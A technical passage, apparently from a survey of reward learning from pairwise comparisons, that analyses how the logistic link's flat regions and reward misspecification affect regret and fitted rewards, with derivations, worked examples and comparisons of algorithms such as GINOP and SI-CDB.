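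A reward learner can simulate comparisons exactly if each reward has independent standard Gumbel noise. Saha and Gopalan report which of two noisy rewards is larger, without calculating σ, and this gives exactly one Bradley–Terry comparison. T rounds of pairs correspond to 2T rounds of single actions, and the reward learner's regret is exactly twice the average regret of the pairs. They used this to prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √(dT) when rewards are exactly linear. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) uses the same simulation to prove lower bounds on finding the best action, and *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) transfers a bound from ordinary bandits to dueling bandits by a similar reduction.

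Saha and Gopalan's simulation does not require the rewards to be linear. Any lower bound for misspecified rewards with Gumbel noise, including the needle bound, therefore also transfers to learners that see only comparisons, although Saha and Gopalan did not state this consequence.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

The lower bounds leave open whether comparisons make the amplification worse than √d. With a known link and unlimited repeats, they need not. The learner fixes one reference response, c, and compares another response, a, with it n times. If a wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the learner estimates the reward gap by inverting the link:

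r(a) − r(c) ≈ log(p/(1 − p)).

As n grows, the estimate converges to the true gap. The learner can do this for each action in a good experimental design and then fit the weights by least squares, as it would with observed rewards. The only difference is that the unknown r(c) shifts every estimate by the same amount. An extra feature that equals 1 for every action accounts for this shift, so the fit has d + 1 features instead of d.

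The estimator of Lattimore and colleagues tolerates errors in its readings. If each estimated gap is accurate to within η, their theorem puts every prediction within

ε + (ε + η)√(2(d + 1))

of the true reward, up to the constant shift. As with observed rewards, the loss is at most twice this amount. For 1,000 features, the limit is about 91.5ε + 89.5η. More comparisons shrink η towards zero, and the remaining 91.5ε is almost identical to the 91.4ε for observed rewards.

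The slope of the link affects only the number of repeats. The observed fraction has variance σ'(u)/n, and inverting the link divides the standard error by the slope, so a standard error of η requires about

n = 1/(σ'(u) · η²)

comparisons. This is the usual large-sample approximation, and for η = 0.1 it gives the following numbers.

| Reward gap over the reference | Comparisons needed | Expected wins for the reference |
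|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 950 | 114 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 101 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 100 |

The last column explains the growth. At a large gap, nearly all the information comes from upsets, in which the weaker response wins. The learner needs about 1/η² upsets, however rare they are. With 20 comparisons at a gap of 5, there is an 87% chance of no upsets, in which case the estimated gap is infinite.

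A design for 1,000 features uses about 7,750 actions. If all of them have rewards 5 above the reference, the learner needs about 117 million comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 on each reward gap. To bring all 7,750 estimates within 0.1 at once, it needs roughly 20 times as many. The data requirement can thus become impractically large while the amplification of ε stays the same, because the learner inverts the link before it uses the reward class. The misspecification then enters only in the least-squares step, which works in reward units. A log-loss fit combines the two steps and lacks this protection.

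Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that inversion works for any known link whose slope stays above some α > 0. They restrict the estimate to the range of possible gaps, which rules out infinite values. Their bound on the number of repeats grows as 1/α², or κ², whereas the approximation above grows only as 1/σ'(u). At a gap of 5, these factors are about 22,600 and 150. Their bound is larger because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for a nearly certain outcome varying much less than a fair coin.

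Comparisons reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards only if the link function has some slope. Suppose that the better outcome always wins, and that people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. The learner must choose between outcome 2 for certain and an even gamble on outcomes 1 and 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the preferences and make the certain outcome better, but rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit equally well and make the gamble better. The order is enough for a learner that only has to name the best of the three outcomes, but a learner that uses features to extrapolate from tried actions to untried ones needs the sizes of the gaps.

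### Running reward-based algorithms on preferences

Wang and colleagues turn inversion into a general method for running existing reward-based algorithms on preferences. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy takes several actions in sequence and the record of states and actions is called a trajectory. A bandit is the case with one action per trajectory. They place an interface between the algorithm and the human judges. The interface keeps track of the reward functions in the class that are consistent with the judges' answers so far. When the algorithm requests a trajectory's reward, the interface checks how much these functions disagree about the difference between that reward and the reward of a fixed reference trajectory.

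- If they nearly agree, the interface returns the value that any one of them gives, and no human is involved.
- If they disagree, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface inverts the link, returns the estimated gap, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The returned rewards are slightly wrong, so the method works only for algorithms that tolerate small errors. Let ℓ be the loss the user will accept. An algorithm has tolerance g(ℓ) if it still finds a policy within ℓ of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ℓ). Wang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is of order D²/(α² · g(ℓ)²), up to logarithms, where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class with an added constant. This number doesn't grow with the number of trajectories, because people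 answer only when the remaining reward functions disagree.

The amplification is reflected in the size of the reward errors an algorithm can tolerate. For problems small enough to store a separate value for every state and action, Wang and colleagues show that an algorithm can tolerate errors of ℓ/(4H), where ℓ is the allowed loss and H is the number of steps. This tolerance doesn't depend on the dimension D because the algorithm doesn't extrapolate through features. For a much broader family of problems, they adapt an algorithm whose tolerance is of order ℓ/√D, so reward errors of size g can cause a loss of about √D times g. When the errors come from a finite number of comparisons, the user can compensate by collecting more. If D is 1,000 and ℓ is 0.1, the rewards must be accurate to about 0.003, ignoring constants. At a tie, that takes about 400,000 comparisons per trajectory, instead of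 the 400 needed for an accuracy of 0.1.

Misspecification does not shrink in this way. Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the class, but their definition of tolerance also covers the case where it differs from the best function in the class by at most ε on each trajectory. An algorithm that receives exact true rewards then effectively receives values of that best function with errors of at most ε. If ε is no larger than g(ℓ), the algorithm loses at most ℓ + 2ε. With a tolerance of order ℓ/√D, the loss is of order ε√D.

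The needle problem limits how much error even a better algorithm could tolerate. With 1,000 features and a million actions, any algorithm that takes fewer than about 500,000 samples and succeeds at least half the time can tolerate errors of at most about half of ℓ. As the number of features grows, this fraction falls in proportion to √(log k/d).

The loss of order ε√D requires accurate rewards for every trajectory, so people would have to compare each one with the reference many times. Wang and colleagues reject that approach because of the workload and because training would have to pause for answers. Their interface avoids most of the comparisons by extrapolating, but under misspecification the extrapolation can also amplify ε. A rough calculation gives a total loss of order εD. The interface asks people about up to D trajectories, and the best function in the class can miss each estimated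 gap by 2ε. To avoid discarding that function, the interface has to allow errors of order ε√D in the rewards it returns, which the algorithm can then amplify by another √D. With D = 1,000, the factor multiplying ε rises from about 32 to about 1,000, ignoring constants. This is a heuristic upper limit, and no known example reaches it.

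## When does the flat part of the logistic curve enlarge a fixed reward error?

The flat part of the logistic curve enlarges a fixed reward error when the learner fits rewards with log-loss, the data mix near-ties with saturated comparisons, and the final choice depends on a reward gap that the learner knows only from saturated comparisons. Under these conditions, the flat part can make the squared error from poor coverage about κ/4 times as large, and more data do not help. A learner that inverts the link for each pair before fitting the reward class avoids the problem, but a log-loss fit does both steps at once. This result is a short derivation from a published lemma about the log-loss and a published argument about least squares, not a published theorem.

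### Log-loss as weighted least squares

For each comparison, the log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward function gave to the observed outcome. Even the true reward function has a positive average log-loss, because the verdicts are partly random. What matters for the fit is the excess over that minimum. If the true reward gap of a pair is u and the predicted gap is v, the average excess is

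σ(u) · log[σ(u)/σ(v)] + (1 − σ(u)) · log[(1 − σ(u))/(1 − σ(v))].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses, one that lands heads with the true winning probability and one that lands heads with the predicted probability. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives the same identity for a whole dataset of pairs. So with unlimited data, minimizing log loss selects the function in the class with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences.

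To see how the excess depends on the reward error, write ψ(v) = log(1 + e^v). The log-loss is ψ(v) − v if the first response wins and ψ(v) if it loses, so its average is ψ(v) − σ(u)v. Subtracting the value at v = u gives

excess = ψ(v) − ψ(u) − σ(u)(v − u).

The slope of ψ at u is σ(u), so the excess is the height of the curve ψ above its own tangent line. How fast a curve rises above its tangent depends on its second derivative, which for ψ is σ', the slope of the link. A lemma by Zhang and colleagues makes this exact. For some point ξ between u and v,

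excess = ½ · σ'(ξ) · (u − v)².

Since σ' is at most 1/4, the excess is at most (u − v)²/8. For small errors, ξ is close to u, so the excess is about ½ · σ'(u) · (u − v)².

So a log-loss fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the reward gaps in which each pair has weight σ'(u). The weight is 0.25 for a tie. It is 38 times smaller than that for a gap of 5 and 5,500 times smaller for a gap of 10. If the class contains the true reward function, the weights don't affect the fitted reward, because the true function has zero error on every pair. Otherwise some error is unavoidable, and minimizing the loss puts it on the pairs with small weights.

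When all the pairs are near-ties, the weights are nearly equal and only the frequency of each pair matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proved this for small gaps and showed that the best fit's excess log-loss is then about one eighth of its average squared error. The paper tested this rule on 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The best Bradley–Terry scores had an excess of 0.0034 bits per vote, and the rule predicted 0.0038. The largest log-odds between two models was about 1.8, where the link still has half its maximum slope. But these log-odds are averages over many prompts and voters, and two responses to one prompt can be much further apart.

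The quadratic approximation fails for large errors, and the excess log-loss then also depends on the direction of the error. If the true gap is 5, predicting a gap of 0 gives an excess log-loss of 0.65, because it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a near-certain outcome. Predicting a gap of 10 is an equally large error, but the excess is only 0.027. The better response almost always wins at either gap, so the larger prediction increases the loss only in the rare upsets. The log-loss therefore penalizes a function especially lightly for exaggerating a large gap.

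### From rewards to probabilities and back

This tolerance would be harmless if the learner only had to predict the outcomes of similar comparisons, because a given reward error changes the predicted probability less where the curve is flat. An error of 0.5 in the reward gap changes the winning probability by 0.12 at a tie but by only 0.004 at a gap of 4.6.

The trouble comes when the learner uses the fitted rewards to rank two responses that it never compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied this step. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities for i against k and for k against j determine the probability for i against j. In their example, the data say that i beats k 99% of the time and that k beats j 2% of the time, which implies that i beats j about 67% of the time. They then consider two trained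 models that miss the first figure by about one percentage point in opposite directions:

| Learned probability that i beats k | Implied probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.50 |
| 0.9900 (the data) | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 |

(Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last entry, but their formula gives 0.995.) The two models' predictions are close for the pair in the data but completely different for the pair of interest.

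They also derive the rate at which such errors grow. A small change in the learned probability changes the implied probability by a factor of

σ'(implied gap) / σ'(compared gap).

If the compared pair has a gap of 5 and the implied pair is nearly tied, the factor is about 38. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the factor has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric link that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Any such link must flatten at both ends, so the logistic link is not unusual in this respect.

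In the running example of responses a, b and c, the true probability that b beats c is 0.9900. If the learner's estimate of this probability rises to 0.994 and its reward for a stays correct, the learner ranks b above a. This example doesn't show whether a log-loss fit with unlimited data would make such an error when a better function was available.

### A fit that ranks b above a

A small example shows that it would. Two added responses, d and e, both have a reward of 3. Half the data compare d with e, which is a tie, and the other half compare b with c. The reward class contains only two functions, F and G.

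| Response | True reward | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 3 | 3 |

F's error is at most 0.1, so ε is 0.1. F ranks the responses correctly, except that it separates d and e. G is correct for every response except b, which it overrates by 0.5. A learner that uses F picks a and loses nothing, while a learner that uses G picks b and loses 0.4, or 4ε, in every round.

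The exact formula gives these excess log-losses:

| Comparison | Share of data | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| d with e | ½ | 0.00125 | 0 |
| b with c | ½ | 0.00005 | 0.00105 |
| Average | | 0.00065 | 0.00053 |

G has the lower average excess log loss, so minimizing log loss selects G. F's error of 0.1 on the tie adds more loss than G's error of 0.5 on the saturated pair. Squared error on the reward gaps would reverse the choice, with an average of 0.01 for F and 0.125 for G. The direction of G's error also matters. If G underrated b by 0.5, its average excess log loss would be 0.00073, and minimizing log loss would select F.

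The two functions are hard to tell apart from the training statistics. The total log-loss, including the randomness of the verdicts, is 0.3751 for F and 0.3750 for G. By a rough normal approximation, the learner needs about 540,000 comparisons before G's advantage reaches two standard errors. With far fewer, the learner is about equally likely to choose either function, so collecting more data of the same kind makes it more likely to choose G, the wrong one.

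Comparing a with b directly would expose the error. The true gap is 0.4, F predicts 0.3 and G predicts −0.1. On this pair the excess log-loss is 0.0012 for F and 0.031 for G. G's error of 0.5 adds about 29 times as much log-loss here as in a comparison of b with c. If just one comparison in 200 paired a with b, and the rest of the data stayed the same, minimizing log-loss would select F. The failure therefore depends on which pairs the data contain, and a learner that chooses its own comparisons might avoid it.

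### The product of coverage and curvature

The same construction works at any scale. Suppose that a fraction 1/C of the comparisons have a large gap u and the rest are near-ties. F is off by ε on every gap. G is exact on the near-ties and off by δ on the large gaps. For small errors, the average excess log-losses are

- F: (1 − 1/C) · ε²/8 + (1/C) · ½σ'(u) · ε²
- G: (1/C) · ½σ'(u) · δ²

G is the log-loss fit as long as

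δ² < ε² · [1 + (C − 1)/(4σ'(u))].

If u is the largest gap that can occur, 1/σ'(u) is κ. When C and κ are both large, G's squared error can then reach about

C · κ · ε²/4.

If the final policy depends only on the large gaps, C is also the density ratio between the policy's comparisons and the training data. The construction adapts one by Amortila and colleagues, who showed that least squares on observed rewards can have a squared error of C·ε² on the new distribution. Learning only from comparisons multiplies that error by κ/4, because each saturated pair counts for less in the fit, as if the data contained fewer such pairs by a factor of κ/4.

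The damage can't grow much faster than this, because there is a matching upper bound. Some function in the class is within ε of the truth on every response and therefore within 2ε on every gap, so its average excess log-loss is at most (2ε)²/8, or ε²/2. The log-loss fit's average excess is no higher. By the lemma of Zhang and colleagues, the excess on any pair is at least the squared gap error divided by 2κ, provided κ also covers the gaps that functions in the class predict. The average squared gap error is therefore at most κε² on the training data and C·κ·ε² on a new distribution with density ratio C. This bound is four times the error in the construction. Most of that difference disappears if F overrates one response in each near-tie by ε and underrates the other by ε, which makes its gap error 2ε.

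In reward units, the curvature multiplies the error by √(κ/4). For the logistic link, 1/σ'(u) equals e^u + 2 + e^(−u), so this factor is cosh(u/2), which grows like e^(u/2)/2 for large u. The last two columns of the table give the error at each gap that raises the exact log-loss as much as an error of 0.1 does at a tie.

| Largest gap u | κ/4 | √(κ/4) | Overrating with the same cost | Underrating with the same cost |
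|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 38 | 6.1 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 74 | 28 | 3.5 |

The factor √(κ/4) predicts the exact figures fairly well at gaps of 2 and 5. At a gap of 10, it predicts 7.4 in both directions, which is very different from the exact figures. The upper bound relies on the class having a limited range of rewards, which would exclude a function that exaggerates a gap of 10 by 28. Without that limit, there is almost no protection against exaggeration.

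Poor coverage and curvature together can cause severe errors. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, least squares on observed rewards could select a function with an error of almost 0.5. If the 1% of pairs that matter have a gap of 5 and the rest are ties, the log-loss fit could exaggerate that gap by 5.6 or understate it by 2.1. In the example with F and G, where C is only 2 and the saturated gap is 4.6, the formula allows an error of 0.51, and the exact calculation allows b to be overrated by about 0.56.

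Flatness alone does not enlarge the error, because only the ratio between the weights matters. If every comparison in the example paired b with c, F would have an excess log-loss of 0.00005 and G would have 0.00105, so a learner with unlimited data would correctly choose F. Both losses would be small, so the learner would need many comparisons to tell them apart. The enlargement also requires a class in which a function can reduce its errors on near-ties by increasing those on saturated pairs, which is impossible if all its errors shift up or down together.

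A reversed ranking is not in itself evidence of saturation, because a log-loss fit can also reverse a ranking when every comparison is on the steep part of the curve. In an example by Xing, people notice some differences between responses more easily than others, so the log-odds of their choices do not match any set of rewards. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, with each pair equally common. The majority is right about every pair, but the best Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. Raising B's score improves the fit to the large log-odds for B over C by more than it worsens the fit for A over B.

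### Why some bounds contain κ and others √κ

Published regret bounds contain κ, √κ or neither in their main term, largely because their analyses handle noise differently. If a learner estimates the reward gap u by inverting the link after n comparisons of one pair, the standard error is 1/√(σ'(u) · n), which is √κ/√n at the largest gap. Assuming that every outcome is as noisy as a fair coin flip gives κ/(2√n) instead.

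Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, trace the factor κ in earlier work to this kind of mismatch. Those analyses combined the steepest slope of the curve with the flattest, although the two never occur at the same point. The paper studies the logistic bandit, in which a learner picks one action and sees a binary reward, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. Earlier bounds were of order κ·d√T. Faury, Abeille and colleagues reduced this to √κ·d√T by using an inequality that depends on the actual variance of each outcome. With a second algorithm, they moved κ into a separate term that grows only with the square of log T. If one user in a thousand clicks, κ is about 1,000 and √κ is about 32.

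The last of these bounds depends partly on how Faury and colleagues measure regret. They count lost clicks, so a learner loses little by misjudging an action on the flat part of the curve. This reasoning does not apply to a preference learner whose regret is measured in reward units. For dueling bandits with linear rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several earlier algorithms with regret of order κ·d√T, including the one by Bengs and colleagues.

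All these factors multiply an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a typical bound for a fixed dataset of n comparisons. If the true reward is linear in d known features, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-loss fit's error on the reward gaps in the data is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Whatever the constant, this error goes to zero as n grows. Under misspecification, the factor √κ multiplies ε, and the product remains however large n becomes.

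For a fixed ε, the loss that the learner minimizes determines whether the factor is √κ or κ. The log-loss gives each squared gap error a weight of σ'(u), which leads to √κ. If the learner instead minimizes the squared difference between predicted and true winning probabilities, the weight becomes σ'(u)², because a small gap error changes the probability by σ'(u) times that error. Repeating the calculation with F and G then gives an error of up to about √C · (κ/4) · ε. At a gap of 5, the curvature would multiply the error by 38 instead of 6.

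The two measures differ in the same way in the worked example, where F is about 1.2 times as bad as G by log-loss and 41 times as bad by squared error in probabilities. The gap is smaller under log-loss because log-loss penalizes a given change in probability more heavily when the outcome is nearly certain.

### What a different learner could do

The factor √κ is a property of the log-loss fit and the data, not a lower bound for every learner. The data in the example with F and G contain enough information to identify the better function, whereas in the needle problem no learner can find the best action quickly. With enough comparisons of b with c, a learner can estimate the true gap of 4.6, and F's gap is closer to that value than G's. The log-loss fit selects G only because it gives more weight to the tie.

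One alternative is to weight all pairs equally, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does in defining its target. When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the paper's target is the set of scores whose gaps are closest to the true log-odds in squared error. In the example, this criterion selects F. Equal weighting makes the estimates noisier, because the estimated log-odds of saturated pairs depend on rare upsets. The log-loss limits that noise by giving such pairs little weight, which is efficient when the class contains the truth but causes lasting error when it does not.

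Equal weights remove κ but not the density ratio C. For squared loss, Amortila and colleagues remove C with disagreement-based regression, which compares two functions only on the inputs where their predictions clearly differ. They leave the extension to other losses open. A short derivation shows that, with unlimited data, the same idea removes both κ and C for the log-loss.

Let g be the function in the class that is within ε of the truth on every response. Its gaps are off by at most 2ε. Wherever a rival's predicted gap differs from g's by at least 6ε, the rival's gap is off by at least 4ε. Both excess losses are proportional to the slope of the link somewhere near the same true gap u. As Faury and colleagues note, the slope of the logistic curve never changes faster than its own value, so over a distance x it changes by a factor of at most e^x. The rival's excess loss is therefore at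 least

4 · e^(−6ε)

times that of g. This is more than 1 whenever ε is below about 0.23, however flat the curve is at u. On the pairs where the two functions clearly disagree, g always has the lower log-loss, and the rival can no longer make up for its errors there with small gains on near-ties. The rule can then select only functions whose gaps are within 8ε of the truth on the pairs in the data, whatever the values of C and κ.

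This guarantee is useful only when the amplification would otherwise exceed a factor of about 8. In the worked example, the threshold of 6ε is 0.6, but F and G differ by only 0.4 on b against c, so the rule could still select G. The curvature also matters again when data are limited, because the learner needs enough upsets in the data to tell g from its rivals on saturated pairs. The rule is also as hard to compute as the original version.

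## Can a learner that chooses its comparisons avoid the curvature factor?

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can keep the curvature factor κ out of the main term of its regret, as long as the true reward lies in its reward class. Two papers from September 2026 prove this for general reward classes. Their algorithms mostly compare responses that both look good. These have similar rewards, so the comparisons fall on the steep part of the logistic curve. Neither theorem covers a fixed misspecification ε. A heuristic extension suggests that ε would add two terms to the regret per round: one of about ε√d, with no factor of κ, and another in which κ multiplies ε².

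### How κ left the leading term

The factor κ first appeared in bounds for logistic bandits. Filippi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order κ·d√T in 2010 and conjectured that κ could be reduced to √κ. Faury and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2020. Their second algorithm, which bases each action's exploration bonus on the slope of the logistic curve at that action, improved the bound to order d√T + κd², up to logarithmic factors.

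In 2021, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes sharpened the leading term to d√(sT), where s is the slope of the curve at the best action, and proved a matching lower bound. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) describes similar bounds for other link functions. These bounds measure regret in lost clicks, so a flat curve makes the regret smaller. If people click on even the best advertisement only once in a thousand views, s is about 0.001, and the leading term is 16 times smaller than at the steepest point of the curve. But if regret is measured in reward units, the leading term becomes d√(T/s), which is 16 times larger than at the steepest point.

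Zhang and colleagues credit Di, He and Gu's work on adversarial feedback with removing κ from the leading term for dueling bandits with linear rewards. That method relies on matrix arguments with no direct counterpart for general reward classes.

Analyses of general classes usually use the eluder dimension. In the standard analysis, given in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the leading term is multiplied by the ratio of the link's steepest slope to its flattest, which is κ/4 for the logistic link. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that a better calculation of the same dimension can't remove the problem, because for some linear classes the dimension grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The growth they prove is extremely slow, with an exponent of at most S/4,300, where S is the range parameter, so the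 result concerns scaling and not realistic problem sizes.

Their remedy is the localized eluder dimension. It is defined using lists of comparisons in which, for each new comparison, some function in the class has a total excess log-loss of at most ω on the earlier comparisons but more than ω on the new one. The ordinary eluder dimension is the length of the longest such list, for any ω above a small minimum. The localized version also caps ω, which excludes the large errors that bring in κ. For linear rewards and a cap of about 1/(4κ), the longest list has order d comparisons, up to logarithms. The analysis then has to count the rounds with large errors separately.

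Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this count was wrong in the linear case. The proof controlled errors only on the actions the learner played, but the localization required accuracy on every action. The objection appears to concern an earlier version of the paper. The corrected paper revises the definition and credits Abeille, one of the objectors, with finding a serious error. Zhang and colleagues use the revised definition.

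### GINOP picks both responses at once

Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid a separate localization step by building the slope of the link into the dimension itself. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps a set of plausible reward functions, whose total log-loss on past comparisons is close to that of the log-loss fit r̂. In each round it picks the pair x, x′ with the highest value of

r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

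Here ω(x, x′) is the largest difference between the reward gaps that any two plausible functions assign to x and x′. Suppose the estimated rewards of a, b and c are 5, 4.6 and 0, with ω(a, b) = 1 and ω(a, c) = 3. The pair a, b then scores 10.6, a with itself scores 10, and a with c scores 8. The learner compares a with b, although it is less certain about c.

This rule ensures that the average regret of a round is at most ω(x, x′), provided the true reward is in the plausible set. Let x* be the best response. The pair x*, x′ scored no higher than x, x′, so

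r̂(x*) − r̂(x) ≤ ω(x, x′) − ω(x*, x′).

The same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The true gap between x* and either chosen response can exceed its estimate by at most the corresponding ω. Adding these inequalities cancels every term that involves x*, leaving only the uncertainty about the pair the learner compares.

Low regret also guarantees a steep link. If the average regret of a pair is ρ, the two rewards differ by at most 2ρ. A pair with an average regret of 0.5 therefore has a gap of at most 1, where the link's slope is at least 0.197. Saturated comparisons can occur only in rounds with high regret, and the proof counts the regret from those rounds in a separate term.

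To bound the total uncertainty, Ben Yahmed and colleagues define the locally sensitive eluder dimension. As before, it is the length of the longest list of surprises, but it measures the surprise at a new pair by the squared gap error times the slope of the link at the true gap. A large gap error on a saturated pair is then only a small surprise, because it hardly changes the predicted outcome. For linear rewards this dimension is of order d, up to logarithms and factors that depend polynomially on the reward range. The regret is at most of order

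d√(T/σ′(0)) + κd³.

Since σ′(0) is 1/4, the first term is 2d√T, which matches the known lower bound of order d√T. But the second term can stay larger for over a trillion rounds. If rewards range from −5 to 5 and d is 10, κd³ is about 22 million, and 2d√T exceeds that only after about 1.2 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 rounds with 30 responses ("arms") to choose from and averaged its regret over 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than three algorithms whose bounds contain κd√T. It also beat two neural-network methods on a cosine-shaped reward. In a test with a kernel method, which models the reward as a smooth curve, GINOP beat two other algorithms and performed about as well as MR-LPF, an earlier algorithm whose bound also has no κ in the leading term.

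The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence for the bound itself. In the linear test, the largest possible gap was 4, so κ was at most 57. With 10 features, κd³ is about 57,000, but a learner that chose the worst response every time could lose at most 8,000 in 2,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative for a test of that length. The true reward was also exactly linear, so the test did not involve misspecification.

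### SI-CDB picks a target and then an opponent

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SI-CDB, picks the two responses in turn. It also handles contexts, so the prompt can change from round to round. The learner first computes the log-loss fit r₁ and takes the response with the highest fitted reward as its target, a. It then searches over all responses b and all plausible functions r for the highest value of

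2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

Apart from a constant, this score is the fitted reward of b plus twice the amount by which r(b) − r(a) exceeds r₁(b) − r₁(a). A response is therefore a good opponent if its fitted reward is high, or if, under some plausible function, the fit underrates it relative to the target.

The proof depends on the coefficients 2, −1 and −2. Let e₁ be the error of r₁ on the gap between a and b, and let e₂ be the error on the same gap of the plausible function that the search selected. Zhang and colleagues show that the summed shortfall of the two responses is at most e₁ + 2e₂. As in GINOP, both errors concern the pair that the learner compares, and the bound does not depend on the unknown best response.

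The analysis then divides the rounds at a threshold u.

- If both errors are at most u, the summed shortfall is at most 3u. The true gap between a and b is then also at most 3u, and each predicted gap is at most 4u. The slope is at least σ′(4u) over this range, so κ does not appear.
- If either error exceeds u, the comparison may be saturated. But the function with the large error then has an excess log-loss of at least u²/(2κ) on that comparison. The plausible set limits each function's total excess log-loss on past comparisons, so such rounds can't happen too often.

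The algorithm doesn't need to know which kind of round it is in, because the threshold appears only in the proof. For linear rewards between −B and B, the regret is at most of order

d√(BT) + d²B²κ².

The lower-order term contains κ² because the bound on the localized dimension requires a very small threshold, with u² = 1/κ. Even slight errors then count as large, and it takes many comparisons to rule out a function with a slight error. With B = 5 and d = 10, this term is about 1.2 trillion. Each round adds at most 20 to the regret as defined here, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 60 billion rounds, again ignoring constants.

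Both algorithms are also hard to run for general reward classes, because each round requires a search over all plausible functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating the search with gradient steps, but their theorem assumes an exact solution.

### Why good pairs are close to a tie

Both results depend on the fact that the ideal pair is the best response compared with itself. The reward gap of that pair is 0, where the slope of the logistic curve is 1/4, however high or low the response's reward is. Single ratings lack this property. In a logistic bandit, which learns from yes-or-no ratings, the best action can lie on a flat part of the curve, as with an advertisement that almost nobody clicks. Learning from comparisons can therefore be easier than learning from yes-or-no ratings.

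This advantage depends on choosing two good responses, because a comparison between the best response and a very bad one is saturated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should control the regret of both responses even if only the first one matters. Even in a service where users keep the better of two responses, pairing a good response with a poor one slows the learning that improves later responses.

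Two other papers avoid saturation by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the slope is never below 0.197 and κ is at most 5.1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that is penalized for moving away from a reference policy. The learner samples one response from its current policy and the other from the reference policy, without searching for informative pairs. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound in this setting. With a wider range of rewards, comparisons would saturate if the reference policy's responses were much worse than the current policy's.

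Near-ties can also help a learner measure a large gap. If two responses differ by 10 in reward, measuring the gap to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million direct comparisons, as calculated earlier. Suppose nine other responses lie between them, one unit apart. The learner can measure each of the ten small gaps and add the results. The ten variances must add up to 0.01, so each gap needs 10/(σ′(1) · 0.01), or about 5,100 comparisons. The total is about 51,000, which is 43 times fewer.

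Longer steps reduce the total further, to about 23,000 with three intermediate responses spaced 2.5 apart. With the best spacing, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially. But the learner has to find suitable intermediate responses, and showing poor ones adds regret. It often doesn't need the exact gap anyway, since a response 10 worse is clearly inferior and can be dropped.

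The chain also shows how near-ties can make misspecification worse. Suppose the learner's class contains only rewards that rise linearly along the chain. The learner could then measure one link and multiply by ten, which takes the same 51,000 comparisons for the same standard error. But if the true reward departs from the line by up to ε, the measured link can be off by 2ε, and multiplying by ten makes the error 20ε. Measuring all ten links avoids this problem because the departures at the intermediate responses cancel in the sum. Near-ties therefore reduce noise, but extrapolating from a small gap to a large one can still amplify misspecification.

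### What changes when the reward class is wrong

Choosing comparisons does correct the error in the earlier example, where the log-loss fit selected G, which wrongly ranked b above a, over the more accurate F. If F and G are both plausible, GINOP and SI-CDB each choose to compare a with b, whichever function currently fits better. By a rough normal approximation, F leads by two standard errors after about 170 such comparisons, whereas with the fixed data it took about 540,000 comparisons for G to lead by as much.

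With only two functions, the learner can easily keep the better one. For a larger class, the proofs rely on the true reward staying in the plausible set, but under misspecification the true reward is not in the class. The natural substitute is the best function in the class, whose expected excess log-loss is at most ε²/2 per comparison. Over T rounds this excess can reach ε²T/2, while the published width of the plausible set grows only logarithmically with T, so the set may eventually exclude the best function.

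This might take many rounds, because the published width is large. With rewards between −2 and 2, 10 features, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, ε²T/2 exceeds Zhang and colleagues' width after about 30 million rounds. A practical version with a narrower set would have the problem much earlier.

One possible repair is to widen the plausible set by ε²T/2. No published theorem analyzes this change, so what follows is a heuristic sketch for linear rewards. Write β for the original width, which is of order d up to logarithms and the reward range. In GINOP's proof, the leading term has the form √(T · width · d). Replacing β with β + ε²T/2 gives, up to constants and logarithms,

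d√T + ε√d · T.

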